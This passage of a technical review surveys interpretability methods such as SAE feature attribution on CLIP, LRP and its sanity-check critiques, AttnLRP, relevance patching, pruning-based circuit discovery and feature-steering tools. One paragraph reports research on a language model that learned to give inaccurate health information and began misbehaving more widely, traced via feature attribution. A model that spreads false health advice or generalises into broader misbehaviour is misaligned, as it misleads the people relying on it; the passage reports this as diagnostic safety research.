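The SAEs had 30,000 features, at most 64 of them active at once, and took 3 to 16 hours to train on one GPU, depending on the CLIP model. Because they were applied only to the final image vector, the scores connect features to the output and not to one another, so the result isn't a circuit as Anthropic or OpenAI uses the term.

Dreyer and colleagues did not test either of their methods against Anthropic's graphs or OpenAI's sparse models. The four approaches differ as follows.

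| Method | Units | Extra training | Reconstruction error | Model studied | How it scores links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE (Dreyer and colleagues) | Neurons split by their inputs | None | None | ResNet image classifiers | Activation times gradient, one layer down |
| CLIP study (Dreyer and colleagues) | SAE features | 3 to 16 GPU hours | Kept as an error term | CLIP | Activation times gradient, feature to output |
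| Circuit tracing (Ameisen and colleagues) | Transcoder features | High up-front cost, up to 30 million features | 11.5% and 21.7% | Language models | Activation times gradient, with attention fixed |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Neurons and channels | A whole new model | None | Small language models | Nonzero weights, selected by ablation |

The CLIP study's results on SAE features as units of analysis are also mixed. For one large CLIP model, the 17,455 features that fired often enough to analyse received 5,363 distinct labels. The directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main axes of variation in data, received fewer than 500 distinct labels. Part of this difference arises because PCA can't produce more directions than the vector has dimensions, which is 1,024 in this model.

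Most of the SAE features also had unexpectedly low clarity: the images that activated them most didn't look much alike. Features that activated more strongly tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. Features that fired more often also tended to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparser features are easier to interpret.

### What the CLIP scores uncovered

The scores were most useful for finding errors. Dreyer and colleagues first recorded how relevant each feature normally is for images of a class. They then looked at images from other classes that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any feature whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above normal. They inspected the results by hand and identified 232 failure cases. Ambiguous words such as "crane" accounted for 76, and compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" for 78. Another 21 involved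 text visible in the image, and 57 involved spurious visual correlations. Two thirds of the failures came from the wording of the prompt, and studying image features alone would not have revealed this.

The medical test used a version of CLIP for skin lesions, with a linear classifier trained on top to recognise melanoma. Two of the most relevant SAE features encoded a red or pink hue in the background and favoured the non-melanoma class. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent, as expected from the scores.

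Reddening an image can change many features at once, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the two features identified from the scores. Dreyer and colleagues' repair of the classifier is better evidence. They retrained it while adding random noise along a direction estimated from images with high and low activation of one red feature. The same colour change then reduced its melanoma accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, instead of 21.

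OpenAI researchers working in mechanistic interpretability arrived at nearly the same method. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) scored SAE features in a language model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more widely. They scored each feature by gradient times activation, with activation measured from its average instead of from zero, and compared the scores for bad and acceptable answers to the same prompts.

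They then steered the model by adding or suppressing one feature at a time. More of the 100 features with the highest attribution difference could change the behaviour than of the 100 whose activation differed most. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because the activation ranking contrasted two models and the attribution ranking contrasted answers from one. They suggest refining the score with Integrated Gradients or LRP where the gradient is unreliable.

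Dreyer's group has since added steering. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, keep the score from the CLIP study but warn that a feature with high attribution may only correlate with a prediction. Their tool lets a user scale a feature's activation from zero to double its original value and rerun the model.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried it on two CLIP errors. Seven recognised that visible text had caused one error, and all eight recognised the other as a gender bias in the model's job labels. All eight corrected both errors by steering, sometimes without identifying the cause or the feature responsible.

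## Whether attribution scores show what a model computes

An attribution method computes its scores in one backward pass, without changing anything in the model. Since 2018, critics have doubted that such scores show how a network reaches its predictions. Their best argument is that a method can't be explaining the prediction if it gives the same explanation for "cat" as for "dog", or for a trained network as for one with randomized weights.

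### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back towards the input, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. If a method's heatmaps for this network match those for one trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't reflect any relationship between images and labels.

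Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed scores lost their correlation with the original ones almost at once, a change that anyone judging by eye would have missed.

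The main experiments left out LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested it and found that the outcome depends on the propagation rule. The basic rule passed, because in a ReLU network it amounts to gradient times input. But LRP users often prefer a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$r_l = (\alpha Z_l^+ - \beta Z_l^-)\, r_{l+1}$$

Here $r_l$ is the list of relevance scores in layer *l*, and $Z_l^+$ and $Z_l^-$ hold the shares that come from positive and negative contributions. The weights satisfy α − β = 1. When α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count.

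| LRP rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Passes | Passes |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Fails | Fails |
| α = 2, β = 1 (the most common setting) | Fails | Fails |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Fails less clearly | Fails |
| Basic rule in dense layers, αβ rule in convolutional layers | Partly passes | Fails |

With the positive-only rule, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were practically identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens because each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to nearly the same direction.

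A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes 75 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25 per cent to the other. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the one for "dog" starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the first unit holds 75 per cent of the relevance for "cat" and 25 per cent for "dog", a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap halves with every further layer, so after ten layers it is about a tenth of a percentage point and the two explanations are practically identical.

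The mixed rule in the last row of the table was meant to restore sensitivity to the class. On VGG-16, the heatmaps did respond to randomised weights, but the dense layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not change which details stood out within them.

### What carries over to concepts

CRP relies on the same assumptions as LRP, so the proof applies wherever CRP uses a positive-only rule. How much this matters depends on the layer, because a channel's score depends only on the layers between that channel and the output. With the mixed rule on VGG-16, relevance reaches the last convolutional layer through dense layers alone, where the problem doesn't arise. Channels in earlier layers are more exposed to it. In the CRP paper's ablation test, the top-ranked channels carried most of the output, but the test used a late layer, so it doesn't show that the scores are reliable in earlier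 ones.

CRP's heatmaps are more vulnerable than its late-layer scores because CRP traces each heatmap from a channel down through the convolutional layers to the pixels, and explanations converge along that path. Two channels active in the same place could therefore get similar heatmaps even if they respond to different details.

Other objections apply only to pixel heatmaps, where a surviving outline can mislead a viewer. A channel's score is a single number, so it has no outline. PURE and the CLIP study use activation times gradient, which the convergence proof doesn't cover, though gradients have their own weaknesses.

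### The defence of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied to the 2018 tests. Samek and Lapuschkin are co-authors, but Dreyer isn't. Binder and colleagues noted that LRP and Guided Backpropagation do badly on tests that randomise the model, yet both clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on tests that alter the image. For the image tests, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images.

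They give two reasons for the conflict. First, the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps favours noisy ones. Two maps of random speckle count as very different, so a method with noisy heatmaps scores very well, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy. Second, randomising upper layers changes a network less than one might expect. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged, and the class scores stay correlated with the original ones. Even without skip connections, regions with strong activations will probably dominate the output, because random weights seldom let weak activations outweigh strong ones. A faithful explanation should therefore stay partly the same too.

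Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but they object to using it to rank methods.

The result also depends on the task, a separate flaw that Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reported in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate model to recognise each. On these images, the heatmaps highlighted the object that each model needed and looked different from those of a random network, so even Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

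These replies weaken the 2018 tests more than they weaken Sixt and colleagues' argument. Sixt and colleagues also ran a test that left the network intact and changed only the class to be explained, and another that sent two random sets of relevance scores backwards through the network and checked whether they came out alike. Neither test randomises any weights, so skip connections and strong activations can't account for the results. LRP did well in the test with blurred patches, but this doesn't refute their argument, because when a photograph contains one object, a method that finds the object will do well even if it ignores the class. Guided Backpropagation also did well in that test, although its heatmaps stay the same when the last layer is random.

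*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests a more modest reading: these heatmaps represent the input information used in a decision and don't score the inputs. That would explain why they can expose a watermark despite failing the tests. But this reading isn't enough for CRP, because CRP adds up relevance and compares the totals between channels.

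### Extending LRP to transformers

Sixt and colleagues studied convolutional networks. Language models raise a different problem because LRP's basic rule divides up a weighted sum, but attention multiplies activations by one another and passes them through a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), on which Dreyer is third author, reports that earlier adaptations of LRP were either numerically unstable or not very faithful. One of the better ones passed no relevance back through the softmax.

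AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the actual input, which gives the rule

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ the matching output. Whatever the approximation misses goes to a bias term and isn't passed on. The justification is that a softmax over *N* inputs outputs 1/*N* for each even when all the inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from them.

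With this rule, relevance can reach the calculations that decide where attention goes, which Anthropic's circuit tracing leaves out by holding attention fixed. But some relevance ends up in a term that includes approximation error, so the documentation for LXT, the accompanying software, goes too far in saying that users "know exactly how important each neuron is". *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds that LRP methods for transformers lose relevance because they overlook positional encoding, the signal that represents word order.

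Achtibat and colleagues report that their method is more faithful than competing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", they also switched off a neuron associated with cold and activated others, which changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". Only switching off the cold neuron is evidence about what produced "Arctic", because activating a neuron just shows how it can affect the output.

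### Attribution against patching

A more direct test is to compare attribution scores with the results of interventions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for eight language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle work at TU Berlin, and their co-author Neel Nanda had introduced attribution patching in 2022.

The task was indirect object identification. Given "Then, Anna and Ben went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Ben". The researchers built 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, patched activations from one prompt into the other, and recorded the effect on the output. They then tried to predict these effects with the formula

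$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^{\top} g$$

where *n* is a component's activation. In attribution patching, *g* is the gradient. In relevance patching (RelP), it is a coefficient from LRP, namely the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. The cost is the same, two forward passes and one backward pass.

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's predictions had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006), while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better across the other models, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream (the running total that carries information from layer to layer), with smaller gains for attention outputs.

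Part of the reason is layer normalisation, which rescales activations according to their spread. A large change to one component alters the scaling of everything else, so a gradient, which describes only small changes, predicts the result badly. RelP treats the scaling factor as constant.

Saturation is another common cause of misleading gradients. For example, a unit might add two inputs and cap its output at 1. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, because a small change to either input leaves the sum above the cap. But removing the first input reduces the output from 1 to 0. LRP can pass the relevance through the cap and divide it in proportion to the inputs, which gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. These scores match how much the output falls when each input is removed. LRP has no such advantage in the earlier ReLU example, where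 the output was zero and there was no relevance to divide.

When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the limit, but removing both takes the output to 0. The gradient is zero, and so is the effect of patching either input alone, so both methods fail to show that the output depends entirely on the pair. LRP gives each input 0.5, which is a reasonable way to divide credit but wrongly predicts the effect of ablating a single input.

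RelP's correlation of 0.956 should therefore count only as success in predicting the effects of replacing one component at a time. The correlation would also be just as high if every predicted effect were too large by the same factor. The researchers acknowledge that RelP requires choosing suitable LRP rules for each architecture, and that they tested only tasks with ready-made prompt pairs and one-word answers.

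They also looked for circuits of SAE features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found using Integrated Gradients with ten integration steps. Around 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported only roughly 100 neurons, so choosing a better score doesn't settle the dispute over units.

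Fast attribution methods can miss components that work together. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that attribution patching discards the "S-inhibition heads" when producing a very small circuit for indirect object identification. These attention heads work together to help steer the model away from the repeated name. Gu and colleagues kept them by using attribution only for a generous first selection, then running a slower search that optimises the circuit as a whole. The combined method was 46 per cent faster than the baseline algorithms and no less faithful.

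*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports more favourable results for attribution on sparse autoencoder features. It tests how well an attribution score and a coefficient used to select features match the measured effect of steering a feature. Attribution predicted the effect, while the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large and had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. However, the steering was very gentle, with a median change of less than a tenth of a per cent in the answer's probability, and gradients should be accurate for changes that small.

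### Pruning and the choice of examples

Dreyer's group has used LRP to find circuits in language models, in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025). They score components as small as single weights on a set of reference examples, average the scores, and delete the least relevant components step by step. They stop before performance on the task falls below a threshold, and call what remains the circuit. To correct a model, they compare scores from toxic and ordinary text and delete the weights that matter mainly for the toxic text. They applied the framework to Llama and OPT models.

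Deleting weights is an intervention, so it is a stronger test than reading attribution scores. It shows that the remaining weights are enough for the task, but a different order of deletion might leave a different circuit that is also enough. Hatefi and colleagues call their circuits "input-independent", in contrast to methods that trace activations for individual inputs. The finished circuit is a fixed set of weights, but Hatefi and colleagues also say that the reference examples strongly influence which weights remain.

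*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows how this kind of pruning can fail in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model's score for the answer, the natural quantity to explain, saturated in every such model. Pruning by it destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely affected perplexity, a standard measure of text prediction, so a routine check would have missed the damage. The paper also found that causal importance can't be localized to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel out. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the backward pass by masking each attention head in turn and measuring how much the model's loss rises. This method is practical for attention heads but hardly for billions of weights.

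Vision circuits depend on the chosen examples as well. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that keeps a neuron only if its place in the circuit is provably stable. Compared with circuits from existing methods, its circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate, had up to 80 per cent fewer components, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. For "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds.

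The result is a reason for caution about any circuit drawn from a single set of images, including intervention-based circuits as well as Dreyer's attribution graphs. But a more stable circuit isn't necessarily a more complete description of the model. If the network does use birds to recognise crocodiles, an auditor needs to know, just as it was useful to learn from SemanticLens that a model used carts to recognise the class "Ox".

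*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer also co-wrote, argues more broadly that concept explanations added after training are not always faithful to the model, and that they often assume concepts to be specific to one class, small in the image or in line with human expectations. CRP doesn't make the first two assumptions, since its channels serve many classes and can respond anywhere in the image. The third does apply to SemanticLens, which uses lists of concepts supplied by the user. *FaCT* proposes a new kind of image classifier in which each concept's contribution to the output can be traced exactly. This classifier stays competitive on ImageNet, but it can't explain an already trained network.

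Samek and Lapuschkin's group at HHI has moved closer to circuit research. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), written without Dreyer, criticises methods that interpret a feature only from the inputs that activate it, because they miss how features interact. The paper builds on transcoders, which provide fixed links between features; heatmaps and CRP graphs do not.

### What practitioners do when they can intervene

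Dreyer helped Labarta and colleagues develop a steering tool for CLIP. The team interviewed eight participants to observe how they moved from attribution to intervention. In each of two debugging tasks, participants first saw only attribution scores, descriptions and example images. The researchers switched on the steering controls once a participant had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress.

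In the first phase, all eight participants looked for connections between features and the wrong prediction. The paper calls this "correlational inspection", which slightly understates what the scores measure, because activation times gradient captures the effect of a very small change. With steering, all eight then tested a feature by changing it and observing the result. Six stated a causal hypothesis beforehand, and the other two found a fix by trial and error.

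Participants' reasons for trusting the explanations changed too. In the first phase, the two who expressed strong trust did so because the explanations seemed plausible. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. One of them had first praised the explanations for being consistent with the prediction, and later valued being able to check a hypothesis. Five participants noted unprompted that their tests had limits. One asked whether changing one feature might also affect others.

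Seven of the eight participants mostly suppressed suspicious features, and only two amplified features that supported the right answer. The researchers suspect that the interface encouraged this by ranking features by their contribution to the wrong prediction. If so, attribution still determined which hypotheses participants tested, and they might never have considered a feature with a misleadingly low score.

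Steering always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. The errors were also easy to spot, and one participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. Participants could fix an error without identifying its cause, so a user who changes a prediction doesn't necessarily learn why the model was wrong.
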